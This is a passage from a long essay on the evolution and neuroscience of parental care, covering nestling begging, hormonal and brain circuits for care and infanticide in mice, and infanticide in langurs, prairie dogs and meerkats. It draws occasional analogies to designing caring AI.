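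To test whether begging itself makes parents work harder, researchers have to change the begging without changing the nestlings' hunger, for instance by playing recorded calls at the nest. *Size matters but hunger prevails*, a study of blue tits, cites experiments in which parents brought more food when begging increased. According to Redondo and Parejo-Pulido, louder calling from the brood and a larger number of open mouths each increase parents' effort. Nestlings can therefore affect how much food their parents bring as well as which of them gets it.

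### Supply and demand evolve together

Researchers can also find out which side controls feeding by looking at what happens over generations. If parents control it, begging hard benefits chicks only when their parents are generous, and is otherwise wasted effort. Selection on the chicks should then bring hard begging and generous feeding together in the same families. If the young control feeding, selection acts mainly on the parents, and parents in families with demanding young should evolve to be less generous.

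The evidence mostly suggests that parents are in control. *Coadaptation of Offspring Begging and Parental Provisioning* (Estramil, Eens and Müller, 2013) lists studies that found the first pattern in great tits, canaries, mice and burying beetles, and the second in burrower bugs. A study of house sparrows found neither. The biologist Mathias Kölliker, who studied the great tits, found that generous feeding went with hard begging only on the mother's side.

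Estramil and colleagues swapped whole clutches of eggs between 34 canary nests so that no parent raised its own chicks. They scored the chicks' begging after 60 and 90 minutes without food. Foster chicks grew faster with parents whose own chicks, raised in another nest, begged harder. When the researchers counted feeds over two hours, the link was weaker and appeared only for begging scored after 90 minutes without food.

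Chicks that begged more than their foster parents' own chicks grew no faster. Foster mothers with more demanding chicks did not lay fewer or lighter eggs later. Estramil and colleagues took both results as signs that parents control feeding. But the birds had plenty of food, which may have hidden the harm to mothers. In an earlier canary experiment, Camilla Hinde, Rufus Johnstone and Rebecca Kilner found that mothers who had raised more demanding foster chicks laid fewer eggs the following year. Chicks whose begging did not match that of their foster parents' own chicks also grew less well, and they seemed to be harmed more than the mothers were.

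Before they hatch, chicks may adjust how hard they will beg to how generous their parents are. In canaries, something the mother put into the egg affected how hard her chicks later begged, according to the University of Cambridge's *Mother knows best even before birth* (2010). Chicks of generous parents begged more vigorously, while those of less generous parents saved energy by begging less.

Sound can have a similar effect in gulls. In *Lasting benefits of embryonic eavesdropping on parent-parent communication*, researchers played recordings of talkative parents to embryos, then gave the hatchlings to foster parents. These chicks grew faster the more their foster parents called to each other, but chicks that hadn't heard those recordings did not.

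It isn't clear how much of the match is genetic. Fresneau and Müller (2018), in *Flexible communication within bird families*, note that it could also come from parents and chicks adjusting to each other as hunger changes. The balance may not be permanent either. In Kölliker, Ridenhour and Gaba's (2010) model, from *Antagonistic Parent-Offspring Co-Adaptation*, parents and young evolve against each other, and begging needn't reduce the young's fitness. But if chicks mostly fit their demands to what their parents will supply, as the canaries seem to, they control their parents much less than their noisy begging makes it appear.

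### When parents ignore the chick that begs most

Caro and colleagues combined 306 studies of 143 bird species to find out when parents respond to begging. On average, parents favoured the chicks that begged most, but in 17 of the 61 species with suitable data they showed no such preference. A few of those 17 may have seemed to lack a preference only because researchers watched too few nests, since just 23% of the variation in the estimates reflected real differences.

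Caro and colleagues separated species that usually raise every chick from species that lay more eggs than an ordinary year's food will support. Parents in the second group often start incubating before they lay the last egg, so the chicks hatch at different times, and the smallest die if food runs short. Caro and colleagues also classed conditions in each study as good, normal or poor for that population. For example, owls whose vole prey had crashed counted as living in poor conditions.

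In species that usually raise the whole brood, chicks in worse condition begged more. In species that usually lose some chicks, begging was not related to condition overall. Parents in both groups paid more attention to begging when conditions were good, and relied more on body size and features such as mouth colour when conditions were poor.

A cue is a perceptible feature that triggers care and indicates something the parent can't see. A chick's body size is a cue to its chance of survival. According to the University of Oxford, parents can rely on this cue because a chick can't exaggerate its size. Parents favoured smaller chicks in only 2 of 120 species. The correlation between size and feeding was about 0.46 in species that usually lose chicks and 0.19 in the others.

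A comparison across species can't show that scarcity makes parents ignore begging. Caro and colleagues mention a simpler possibility, that when food is short every chick is hungry and begs equally hard, so begging doesn't help the parent choose between them. But some evidence from within species supports their main explanation. Hihi, a New Zealand bird, became less sensitive to their chicks' mouth colour when researchers gave them extra food. Alpine swifts that breed early, when food is plentiful, favour chicks whose skin reflects less ultraviolet light, while late breeders favour those that reflect more.

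### Control within limits

Nestlings partly control their parents, since they affect how much food arrives and which of them gets it. But that influence depends on a feeding rule shaped by selection on parents. In the worked example, a chick with a need of 5 can get any amount its mother's rule allows by begging more or less. It ends up with 25 units, which is the best amount for her, although 100 would be best for the chick if food came without begging. The young have more control over who gets the food when they scramble for it, and a fetus probably has more control than any nestling because it has direct access to its mother's blood.

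Parents can also evolve to stop responding to begging. A hoopoe mother may feed a larger chick even when a smaller one begs persistently. According to Caro and colleagues, begging has the least effect on feeding when food is short, which is when a small chick most needs it to work. Parents can also respond to the wrong chick, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo.

Hinton is right that a weaker animal can direct a stronger one, but the young can direct a parent only if selection has already made it responsive, and they can't keep it responsive by begging. Similarly, people's requests might direct a much more capable AI only if training has already made it responsive, and the requests might not keep it that way.

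## What inside a caregiver makes it respond?

*Antagonistic circuits mediating infanticide and maternal care in female mice* (Mei, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes how wild female mice that have never bred often kill pups, while nursing mothers devote themselves to them. The same female can do both within a few weeks, though her genes stay the same. Researchers have worked out much of what changes inside her, mostly by studying laboratory mice and rats.

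### How pregnancy prepares a mother

Laboratory mice are gentler than wild ones, and virgin females often look after pups a little. In *Hormone-mediated neural remodeling orchestrates parenting onset during pregnancy* (2023), Ammari, Monaca and colleagues put pups in the cages of female mice before, during and after pregnancy. Virgins took about 478 seconds on average to carry a pup back to the nest, while females on day 18 of pregnancy, shortly before giving birth, took about 40 seconds. Females that met their first pup on day 18 also behaved like mothers, so practice wasn't the reason for the change. Females without ovaries didn't show it.

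The ovaries release oestradiol and progesterone, two hormones that rise steeply during pregnancy. They act on many parts of the brain, but the most important here is the medial preoptic area, a small part of the hypothalamus. The hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain and also helps regulate hunger, body temperature and mating. About a fifth of the nerve cells in the medial preoptic area make a substance called galanin. When Ammari and colleagues removed the receptor for either hormone from these galanin cells alone, virgins behaved as before, but pregnancy no longer made them more maternal, and they were still poor mothers after giving birth.

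Oestradiol makes the galanin cells quieter at rest but easier to excite. Progesterone makes them grow more of the tiny spines that receive signals from other cells. By late pregnancy, fewer of the cells are active at any moment, but they respond more strongly to pups, and their activity better distinguishes pups from other things. Most of the changes in behaviour lasted at least a month after the birth, when the hormones had returned to their earlier levels, so the hormones don't have to stay high to keep the circuit altered.

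Birth further stimulates caregiving. Oxytocin, which makes the womb contract, also acts in the brain, and mice that lack it are slow to start caring for pups. But Jamieson and Kohl report that these mice show surprisingly subtle deficits once they have started. Prolactin, which supports milk production, has a more lasting role. Mice without its receptor in the medial preoptic area still produce milk but don't care for their young.

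### Care without pregnancy

An animal doesn't need the hormones to start caring for young. Virgin rats at first avoid pups, but most start to behave like mothers after six to eight days of constant exposure to them, according to earlier studies cited in *Activation of the tail of the ventral tegmental area*. This works even in rats without ovaries. But the virgins in that paper's own experiment had lived alongside a litter since its birth and never began to care for it. *Roadmap for maternal behavior research in domestic dogs* reports that adult males take about a week and some juveniles only a day. Mice can be faster still. In *Neural circuit plasticity transforms infant neglect into maternal care*, virgin females that had avoided pups changed their preference substantially after a single session of two to three hours with a mother and her litter.

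Virgin mice also learn by watching experienced mothers, which sometimes herd them towards the nest. The basic circuits for care therefore seem to be present in males, juveniles and females that have never bred. Pregnancy activates these circuits quickly and reliably, though experience can also activate them more slowly.

To become a caregiver, an animal has to lose its aversion to pups as well as gain an attraction to them. The aversion makes evolutionary sense because a pup that a virgin female comes across may well be unrelated to her.

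### Cells that start and stop care

To show that particular cells produce care, researchers have to switch them on or off and see what the animal does. *Galanin neurons in the medial preoptic area govern parental behaviour* (Wu, Autry and colleagues, 2014) describes such an experiment from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard. Virgin male mice usually attack pups. The researchers gave these males' galanin cells a light-sensitive protein, so that blue light from an implanted fibre would make the cells fire. With the light off, the males attacked in 18 of 19 trials. When the light came on each time a male touched a pup with his snout, he did not attack in 16 of 18 trials, and often groomed the pup instead.

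They also killed galanin cells in males that had mated. Of the 14 males that lost more than half of these cells, two looked after pups, compared with nine of 12 control males. The controls had the same virus injection but lacked an added gene that the virus needed to kill the cells. Killing a similar share of a different type of cell in the same area did not affect parenting, so general damage to the area can't explain the result.

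But the light produced only part of parental care. The males groomed pups but didn't carry them to the nest or crouch over them, and fathers under the light crouched less than usual because they spent so much time grooming. Some virgin females that lost the cells began to attack pups. Mothers and fathers that lost them stopped caring for pups but didn't attack, so something else must have been holding back attacks in parents.

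Autry, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Urocortin-3 neurons in the mouse perifornical area promote infant-directed neglect and aggression*, looked for cells with the opposite effect. In another part of the hypothalamus, they found cells that were active when virgin males attacked pups but not when mice fought adults, hunted or defended a nest. Silencing these cells with light made virgin males attack pups less, and the effect lasted into the next day. But the males investigated the pups for only as long as before and didn't start caring for them, which suggests that removing hostility doesn't by itself create care.

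Activating the same cells in virgin females made them fetch fewer pups, but didn't significantly increase aggression. Autry and colleagues had to run the session with the light on first, because once a female had cared for pups in a single session with the light off, turning it on never stopped her from caring for them.

Mei and colleagues found a more direct opposition between care and attack in female mice. They stimulated seven brain regions connected to the medial preoptic area to see which would cause attacks on pups. The best candidate was the principal nucleus of the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis. According to NYU Langone Health, where Dayu Lin led the research, blocking this region prevented infanticide nearly every time. Activating it made both virgins and mothers kill pups in nearly all trials, within a second of the stimulation. Cells there and cells in the medial preoptic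 area inhibit each other, so whichever group is more active tends to suppress the other. Motherhood usually shifts the balance from the cells that promote attack to those that promote care.

So a devoted mother mouse still has a working circuit for killing pups. Hinton objects to AI developers covering over bad tendencies, but selection has done something similar in mice, and it usually works. Hunger, however, can make virgin females neglect or attack pups, because cells that signal hunger inhibit the medial preoptic area. Virgins that are already used to pups don't respond this way.

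The same brain cells can drive both care and violence. Jamieson and Kohl describe cells in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Weak stimulation of these cells makes male mice groom pups, while strong stimulation can make the mice kill them. Nobody yet knows how much of this applies to people. Lin cautions that the two regions her group studied exist in humans but may not have the same functions.

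### Working for a pup

A mother rat might carry pups to her nest by reflex, so researchers test whether she wants them by making her do something unnatural to get them. Rats will press a lever for access to pups, and in one set of experiments they pressed more for pups than for cocaine. *What can challenging reproductive contexts tell us about the rat's maternal behavior?* reports that in the first week after giving birth, mother rats also prefer a chamber they associate with pups to one they associate with cocaine.

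A mother rat learns to press a lever because doing so leads to a pup. No wild rat ever reached its young this way, so natural selection can't have built in the action. This is good evidence that pups are a goal for her, and not just a trigger for fixed routines.

Cells that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, help explain how this learning works. In virgin mice getting used to pups, these cells are most active when the mouse touches a pup, and their activity falls as she gets better at retrieving pups. If researchers silence the cells during contact, she retrieves pups less well in future. The cells' activity seems to mark what has just happened as worth repeating, roughly as a reward function does for an AI in training.

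A caregiver may respond for relief as well as pleasure. A mouse pup's distress calls activate cells in its mother's brain that signal something unpleasant, and these cells are also active while she retrieves the pup. Silencing the region that contains them disrupts retrieval. A mother may therefore go to a crying pup partly to stop the noise. But she could also escape the noise by moving out of earshot, which suggests she has other motives too.

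The lever experiments show that a rat wants to be with pups, but she might want that without wanting the pups to do well, and this difference matters for the comparison with AI. Mother mice facing a threat often run towards an exposed pup and carry it to safety instead of fleeing. That looks more like concern for the pup, but it could still be a strong urge to have pups in the nest. Separating the two explanations would require a situation in which the pup was better off outside the nest and the mother could tell.

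### How can genes pick out a child?

A parent who wanted her own child to flourish would be very good at passing on her genes, but genes can't build that desire directly into her brain. Her child doesn't exist when her genome is formed, and she learns during her life what a child is, who her own child is and what is good for it. The brain cells that will come to represent these things have no labels that would let genes target them.

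In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, last revised in 2025, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes describes innate reactions as coming from circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem, while the rest of the brain learns a huge store of concepts. He calls the problem of getting the innate circuits to react to the right concepts a "symbol grounding problem". In his account, genes can help by specifying crude cues, such as a shape, a smell or a sound, and rules for learning from whatever matches those cues.

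Byrnes gives the example of a gosling learning to follow its mother. He proposes that a simple detector in the gosling's brain responds to anything roughly mother-like that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. During those hours, the detector trains another circuit to recognise that particular object in detail. Then the learning stops, and the gosling is rewarded for staying near whatever it learned. The detector is so crude that goslings have become attached to boots and boxes, but it works in nature because the object seen during those hours is almost always the mother. Byrnes offers this as a plausible sketch of the mechanism, not as established neuroscience.

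Parents can direct care to their own young by relying on cues that usually coincide with them. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb in the first hours after giving birth, when the lamb beside her is nearly always hers. If researchers numb part of her amygdala during those hours, she has trouble recognising the lamb later. Male mice seem to rely on the time since mating. *Neurobiology of Maternal Behavior in Nonhuman Mammals* reports that over 90% of them kill pups in the first few days after mating with any female. Wu and colleagues tested males with pups that were not their own. The males still attacked 10 to 12 days after mating, but none did so after 17 to 20 days, when their own pups were about to be born, and by 25 to 27 days all of them cared for pups. This timing can lead a male to care for his own offspring without recognising them, because the pups he meets at that time are usually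 his.

Caregivers also combine cues. In *Studies of Maternal Retrieving in Rats III*, Beach and Jaynes (1956) tested 26 nursing rats. They removed some mothers' sight or sense of smell, or cut the nerves that gave them feeling around the mouth. They sprayed pups with lavender oil, coated them in vaseline, chilled dead ones and sealed live ones in glass vials. They also offered the mothers young rabbits and pieces of meat the size of a newborn rat. Sight, smell, touch and warmth all contributed to retrieval, but no single one was indispensable. Losing two or more senses does cause serious trouble, as Jamieson and Kohl note. Several overlapping cues make a mother less likely to ignore a real pup, but they are all signs that a pup is there, not signs of how its life is going.

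Byrnes suggests one way genes could tie our responses more closely to another's welfare. Seeing someone punched in the stomach activates a concept in our brain that overlaps with the concept of being punched ourselves, so the innate circuits receive a faint version of the signal to cringe. They could use this as a cue to what the other person feels. The cue doesn't have to produce kindness, since envy and gloating also depend on noticing how someone else feels. Byrnes thinks concern arises when the other's feeling lasts long enough to become our own, which gives us a reason to help, or sometimes to look away.

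A parent cares about more than cues. The gosling uses its crude detector for a few hours, after which it is attached to a particular goose. Similarly, a smell or a cry may start a mother's attachment without being what she is attached to. The mother who pulled her toddler back from the road was responding to a danger that the child gave no sign of.

### Babies' faces and cries

In 1943, the zoologist Konrad Lorenz proposed that certain infant features, including large eyes and a small nose, trigger care in adults. In 2009, Melanie Glocker and colleagues edited photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Students found the babies with stronger features cuter and said they felt a stronger urge to look after them. This supports Lorenz's idea about what attracts us, but it doesn't show that the students would actually do the work of caring for a baby.

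Marc Bornstein and colleagues observed 684 mothers with young babies in 11 countries, including Kenya, Japan, Brazil and France. In every country, mothers tended to respond to crying by picking the baby up, holding it and talking to it. This agreement suggests an innate tendency, though mothers everywhere could also have discovered that holding a baby calms it.

Men also change when they become fathers. Lee Gettler and colleagues followed 624 young men in the Philippines for over four years and found that testosterone fell sharply in those who became fathers. Fathers who spent at least three hours a day on childcare had lower testosterone than fathers who did none. In Israel, Eyal Abraham, Ruth Feldman and colleagues scanned the brains of mothers, of fathers whose wives did most of the childcare, and of gay fathers raising babies without a mother. The gay fathers' amygdala responses to their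 babies resembled the mothers' responses. Among all the fathers, the more time a father spent on childcare, the more closely his amygdala was linked with a region used in understanding other people.

At most one man in each gay couple could have been the baby's genetic father, and neither had been pregnant. The result helps explain how adoptive parents can become as attached as other parents. Experience with a baby can have much of the same effect as pregnancy, as it does in rats that live with pups. A single scan can't show that childcare caused the difference, because men who respond strongly to babies may choose to spend more time with them. The hormone study is stronger on this point, since it measured the same men before and after they became fathers.

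### A parental motive that reaches strangers

The psychologist Mark Schaller argues that everyone has a parental motive, whether or not they have children. Superficial signs of infancy trigger it, so people can feel it toward strangers' babies, young animals and even adults with babyish faces. It typically feels like tenderness, and it leads people to both nurture and protect.

A motive to protect someone can easily become a motive to harm whoever seems dangerous to them. In a study of 410 adults, those with stronger protective feelings towards children judged other adults' wrongdoing more harshly, while those with stronger nurturing feelings were more lenient when the wrongdoer was a child. In a study of 450 Americans, most of them without children, thinking about caregiving increased participants' prejudice against Arab Americans if they had been led to see that group as a threat. Nursing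 mice also attack unfamiliar adults that come near their litter.

The evidence for a single motive behind all this is suggestive at best. Questionnaires can show that tenderness and harsh judgement are correlated, but not that one causes the other, and many psychological effects of brief reminders have been hard to replicate. Research in mice provides some support, since some of the preoptic cells active during parenting are also active when a mouse helps another adult. This fits an old idea that helping in general evolved from parental care.

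### One rich drive or several simple ones?

People who want to give AI something like parental care disagree about how much of it is innate. An essay on an online forum proposed recreating the "caring drive" of animals in AI so that researchers could study it. The essay describes this drive as much more complex than hunger or tiredness. A parent has to recognise its young, keep track of them, foresee dangers, including those the young create for themselves, and work out needs that the young can't explain. The essay argues that no list of fixed routines could cover all this, so selection took a more general approach by making parents want good things for their young and leaving the details to the parents' intelligence. It also notes that parental love still works in modern cities, which are very unlike the surroundings in which it evolved.

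Byrnes replied that the instincts specific to infant care are probably "pretty simple things". Hearing a baby cry is mildly unpleasant, looking at a cute, happy one is pleasant, one's own baby smells good, and breastfeeding relieves the discomfort of full breasts. He attributed most of the rest to culture, which teaches parents what to do, and to a general human capacity for empathic concern. Cultures differ in how much they direct this concern towards children.

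A simple goal can produce complex behaviour in an animal that learns well, so we can't infer from the complexity of parental care that the goal behind it is complex. A chess AI can learn elaborate strategies even if winning was the only thing rewarded in its training. Parents also use the abilities involved in care, such as recognising, tracking and predicting, in everything else they do.

The mouse evidence is closer to Byrnes's view. Kohl, Babayan and colleagues (2018) studied how galanin cells coordinate parenting in *Functional circuit architecture underlying parental behaviour*, and The Scientist reports that they found separate pools of cells directing separate activities. *Reproductive function and behaviors* reports that other preoptic cells are needed when a female approaches and retrieves a pup, but that silencing them once she is crouching over it has no effect. This looks like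 a set of fairly simple parts under common control. But Jamieson and Kohl suggest that galanin cells may mainly represent a general parental state, which makes whatever action suits the moment more likely. Even so, a general readiness to look after pups is much narrower than wanting their lives to go well.

Human parents do want that, and studies of mice can't show where the wish comes from. A father who holds his daughter still for a vaccination is making her cry, so none of the simple instincts on Byrnes's list would lead him to do it. The essay could explain this as an innate drive for her welfare overriding the cues. Byrnes could say that the father has learned what good parents do, and that he feels for the child she will be next year as well as the child she is now. Both explanations fit, but Byrnes's is more likely because it requires less of the genes, which can specify only a little.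 However, it depends heavily on a capacity for concern that nobody has yet explained in detail.

The answer affects what an engineer should try to copy. If parents have a rich innate drive to care, learning how it works in the brain might provide most of a design. If Byrnes is right, copying the parts specific to infants would give an AI little more than a liking for people who smile and don't complain, and the engineer should try to understand the general capacity for concern instead.

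## When do caregivers neglect, abandon or kill the young?

In one colony of black-tailed prairie dogs in South Dakota, adults of the same species killed some or all of the young in 51% of litters. Many of the killers were mothers nursing their own pups. Hoogland, Angell and colleagues (1987), in *Demography and Population Dynamics of Prairie Dogs*, watched the colony for 14 years and distinguished four causes of the killing.

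| What happened | Share of all litters |
|---|---|
| A nursing female killed the young of a close relative in her own group | 30% |
| A mother abandoned her newborns, and others in the group killed and ate them | 13% |
| A young male moved into the group and killed the young | 7% |
| A female from outside drove out the residents and killed their young | 1% |

The figure for males is partly an inference. Observers saw males kill pups only twice and found maimed carcasses after six takeovers. In other cases the young disappeared within a few days.

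Biologists use the term infanticide for neglecting or abandoning the young as well as killing them. In 1979 the anthropologist Sarah Hrdy classified infanticide by what the killer or its kin might gain (van Schaik and Janson, *Infanticide by males*). A killer might get food, remove a competitor, save parental effort for other young, or breed sooner. Hrdy put cases where nobody gains in a separate class, pathology.

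Apart from pathology, the rule that explains care also explains neglect, abandonment and killing. Selection favours helping when rB > C, so help is less likely to evolve when the young animal is unrelated to the caregiver, when help would do it little good, or when helping would reduce the caregiver's other reproduction too much. Selection can favour killing the young animal if its death brings a large enough benefit.

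### When a parent gives up

Tamarins are small South American monkeys that often have twins. The newborns together weigh about a fifth as much as their mother, and she relies on males and older offspring to carry them. In *The Past, Present, and Future of the Human Family*, Hrdy (2001) reports decades of records from a captive colony in New England. Mothers abandoned their infants 12% of the time when they had older offspring to help and 57% of the time when they had no help. Those without help usually abandoned their infants within 72 hours of birth and were especially likely to abandon twins or triplets.

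An example with invented numbers shows why help could matter so much. Suppose that with helpers each twin has a 50% chance of surviving, and that raising the pair reduces the mother's expected number of later infants by 0.6. She gains one surviving infant on average and loses 0.6, so selection favours keeping the twins. Without helpers, each twin's chance falls to 20%, and the mother's loss rises to 0.9 because she does all the carrying. She gains 0.4 and loses 0.9, so although she is as closely related to the twins as before, selection favours giving them up.

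The records fit this account but don't prove it, because a mother whose older offspring live with her has also raised young before, and some of the difference could come from that experience.

Parents can also give up part of a brood. Blue-footed boobies, which are seabirds, often lay two or three eggs that hatch several days apart. If food runs short, the eldest chick pecks the younger ones, and the parents don't stop it. Hugh Drummond and Cecilia García Chavelas tested the effect of hunger in the 1980s by taping chicks' necks so that they couldn't swallow properly. The elder chicks became much more aggressive once they weighed about a fifth less than normal.

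When food is short, some bird parents let the younger chick die, which biologists call brood reduction. Suppose the parents bring enough food for one and a half chicks. Sharing it equally could starve both, while feeding the elder first saves one. The spare egg takes few resources to lay, and it can give the parents a second chick in a good year or a replacement when the other egg fails.

Some parents eat the young they give up. In many fish species, the father guards the eggs and can hardly feed while guarding. Guarding 100 eggs takes him about as long as guarding 1,000, so a small clutch may not be worth the time. Andrea Manica tested this in scissortail sergeants, a reef fish, by removing part of the clutch from some nests. Fathers left with few eggs were more likely to eat them and start again.

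Eating only some of the eggs needs a different explanation, since the father goes on guarding the others. He may use the energy to keep guarding, or the remaining eggs may do better with more room. In 2006 Hope Klug, Kai Lindström and Colette St. Mary reported that sand goby eggs survived better at lower density. A father who ate some of his eggs could therefore end up with about as many young as one who ate none.

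Burying beetles match the size of their brood to the amount of food they have. A pair buries a dead mouse or bird, and the larvae feed on it with their parents' help. The female often lays more eggs than the carcass can support. J. Bartlett found in 1987 that parents on small carcasses ate some of the newly hatched larvae, leaving a brood the food could sustain. These beetles can't recognise their own larvae. Experiments by Josef Müller and Anne-Katrin Eggert showed that females kill any larvae that turn up before their own eggs are due to hatch and care for any that turn up afterwards.

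None of these parents has to work out costs and benefits. A beetle only needs a way to keep time, and a tamarin only needs to respond to whether others take the babies from her.

### Killing by males that are not the father

Hrdy went to India in 1971 to find out why male Hanuman langurs sometimes killed infants. In *Revisiting Hrdy 1974*, an interview with Sridhar (2018), she recalled expecting to find social breakdown caused by crowding, like that an earlier researcher had described in rats. She gave up this idea after her first brief stay at Mount Abu, in Rajasthan. Males that had probably fathered the infants in their group tolerated them, and the attacks came from males that had entered from outside.

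In Hrdy's explanation, a new male benefits from killing a nursing infant because the mother then becomes fertile sooner. She rarely ovulates while nursing, and if he waits, another male may replace him before he can breed with her. He is almost unrelated to the infant, so its death barely reduces his own genetic success. The mother loses a great deal, which is why she and her female relatives fight him. Hrdy photographed two old females charging a male that had an infant in his jaws.

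Time's *Animals That Kill Their Young* reports that Hrdy's evidence consisted of 1,500 hours of observation and 39 infants that disappeared. Critics objected that many of these deaths were presumed. Hrdy later agreed that she hadn't separated the presumed deaths from the others carefully enough, and she changed a column heading by hand to "Infants killed or missing" on the copies she sent out.

Other critics thought the behaviour was pathological, or doubted that it could be adaptive. Robert Sussman, James Cheverud and Thad Bartlett were still arguing in 1995 that the evidence was weak and that supporters needed to show a genetic basis for the tendency to kill, according to New Scientist's *Monkey \`murderers' may be falsely accused* (1995). Both sides agreed that killings were much more frequent soon after a new male had replaced the top breeding male, as van Schaik and Janson note.

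Hrdy's account predicts that the killer is not the infant's father, that the mother gives birth again sooner, and that the killer has a good chance of fathering her next infant. In *Infanticide in seasonally breeding multimale groups of Hanuman langurs (Presbytis entellus)*, Borries tested these predictions at Ramnagar in southern Nepal. In about 37,000 hours, observers saw 25 attacks on 11 infants, and one of the attacks was fatal. Nearly all the attackers had joined the group after the infant's birth or conception. Mothers gave birth again after 1.2 years on average if an infant died early in its first year, compared with 2.0 years if it died in its second year and 2.4 years if it died in its third. The attackers stayed at least until the next mating season and kept or improved their rank.

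Borries estimates that infanticide caused between 31% and 63% of infant deaths in the first two years of life. The range is wide because most of these deaths were also unwitnessed. The evidence against crowding as the cause is stronger. Ramnagar's langurs lived in a forest at about 26 animals per square kilometre, and nobody fed them.

In 1999 Borries and her colleagues added DNA evidence from 16 cases in which a male attacked or killed an infant. The male was not the father in any of them. The presumed killers were also the likely fathers of the four infants born after killings. This strongly supports Hrdy's account, but at Jodhpur, another Indian site, researchers judged that five of 12 killings didn't fit it. Nobody has shown that the tendency to kill infants is heritable in langurs. Hrdy pointed to evidence of heritability in rodents, which makes heritability in langurs plausible but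 doesn't fully answer the critics.

Langur males can't test paternity, so they must use a cue. Hrdy suspected that a male tolerates any infant carried by a female he has mated with before. Males left infants alone as long as a familiar female was carrying them, even if the infants had been taken from another troop. A male's history with the mother also seems to affect whether he protects her infant. At Ramnagar, males defended infants in 72% of observed attacks, and every defender had been in the group when the infant was conceived.

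In *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, Lukas and Huchard looked for the conditions that favour this behaviour across 260 species. Males killed infants in 119 of them. To reduce the chance of missing infanticide in the others, Lukas and Huchard counted a species as free of it only if researchers had watched mothers and young in the wild for more than three breeding seasons.

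Males killed infants in 76% of species that don't breed annually, but in only 28% of those that do. In annual breeders, a mother who loses her infant usually can't conceive until the next season anyway. Infanticide occurred in 66% of species that live in stable groups of both sexes, 40% of solitary species and 18% of species that live in pairs. In species where males killed infants, the top male fathered a median of 67% of the young, compared with 35% in species where they didn't.

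Top males also kept their position for less time in species with infanticide, about two birth intervals compared with four. Suppose a new male arrives, on average, when the females are halfway through an interval. Waiting for the interval to end would take a quarter of his time if he lasts two intervals, but an eighth if he lasts four. The figures on paternity and tenure come from only five or six species without infanticide, so they are less reliable than those on breeding and group living.

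Lukas and Huchard found that infanticide in mammals tended to evolve after group living, which gives no support to the proposal that mammals came to live in groups or pairs because of infanticide. They also found that males evolved larger testes after infanticide appeared, a sign that females were mating with more males. Infanticide later disappeared in some lineages with large testes. A male that might be the father risks killing his own offspring, so females seem to have protected their young by making paternity uncertain.

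### Killing by rival females

Researchers have studied killing by females less, although it caused most of the losses in the prairie dog colony. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog (Canis familiaris)* (Vanderheyden, Chaignon and colleagues, 2025) cites a later comparison by Lukas and Huchard, in which females killed others' young in 89 of 289 mammal species. The killers were usually pregnant or had dependent young.

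According to the Max Planck Society's *Infanticide by mammalian mothers* (2019), females are more likely to kill young where conditions are harsh and producing offspring takes a lot of resources. The benefits vary. A territorial female may get more space when a neighbour leaves, and a seal may keep her milk from other mothers' pups. In species where helpers raise the young, a killer's own offspring get more of the help.

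Female prairie dogs living with close kin were as likely to kill pups as those living among strangers, and some killed their own grandchildren. This is consistent with Hamilton's rule. A prairie dog is related to her own pup by 1/2 and to a full sister's pup by 1/4. If the pups have equal prospects, killing her sister's pup increases her genetic contribution to the next generation when it allows her to raise, on average, more than half an extra pup of her own. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that she could gain this much by eating the pup while she is nursing, or by removing a future competitor. They couldn't tell which mattered more.

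Meerkats provide better evidence about the benefit. One dominant female in each group does most of the breeding, and the others help raise her pups. *Infanticide by subordinates influences reproductive sharing in cooperatively breeding meerkats* reports that litters were half as likely to survive their first four days if a subordinate female was pregnant, because pregnant subordinates kill pups too, including the dominant's. In *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats*, researchers gave contraceptive injections to the subordinates in 12 wild groups. The dominant females then drove out fewer subordinates, and the dominants' pups received more food from helpers, were heavier and grew faster.

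The experiment shows that a dominant female does better when others don't breed, so she stands to gain by killing their pups, but it doesn't show that each killing benefits her. Clutton-Brock, Hodge and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptive suppression of subordinate reproduction in cooperative mammals*, found that how often dominants kill subordinates' pups varies with what the dominants are likely to gain or lose, which depends partly on how closely related the subordinates are to them. So kinship can affect killing within a species even if it makes no clear difference between species.

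### Foundlings and wet nurses

Parents in Paris sent about 20,000 of the 21,000 babies born there in 1780 to wet nurses, often in distant villages. Poor mothers left thousands more at foundling homes across Europe, where crowding, disease and a shortage of nurses killed most of them. According to figures Hrdy cites, 68.5% of infants in the Paris homes died within a year in 1751, and 85.7% in 1781.

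Some historians took this as evidence that maternal love is a modern invention. Edward Shorter wrote that these mothers simply "did not care", and Elisabeth Badinter questioned whether a maternal instinct exists. Hrdy disagrees, arguing that most of the families who used wet nurses needed the mother's labour and were buying the best care they could afford. Babies nursed by their own mothers or by a live-in wet nurse had about an 80% chance of survival. Those sent to a village nurse, which cost about 90 livres a year, or several months' pay for a craftsman, had about a 60% chance. Abandoned babies had a 10–20% chance for much of the period.

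Hrdy's distinction between sending a baby to a wet nurse and abandoning it seems right, because parents who wanted a baby dead probably wouldn't have spent so much on a nurse. The payments may not explain all of the difference in survival, since richer families may have had healthier babies.

By one estimate, a human child needs 10–13 million calories before it can support itself, far more than a foraging mother could gather alone. Hrdy therefore proposes that people evolved, as tamarins did, to raise children with help from fathers, grandmothers, siblings and others. She also proposes that a mother's commitment to a newborn depends unusually strongly on whether she can expect that help. Among the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, weaned children grew faster and were more likely to survive if an older female relative helped to feed them.

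This is good evidence that help matters to children, but weaker evidence that mothers evolved to be sensitive to it. A woman with no money and no family doesn't need a special instinct to conclude that she can't keep a baby. A harsh experiment in Paris bears on this. In 1831, 24% of the women who gave birth at La Maternité, a charity hospital, left their babies at the foundling home across the street. When reformers made one group of poor mothers stay with their babies and breastfeed them for eight days, only 10% abandoned them.

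Eight days in hospital did not make these women any richer, so the fall in abandonment is hard to explain if they were deciding on practical grounds alone. Hrdy thinks that contact and nursing built an attachment that competed with the practical judgement. Pressure from the hospital could also have contributed, and nobody knows how many of the mothers gave up their babies later. But the result fits findings in rats and mice, in which contact with pups can trigger care.

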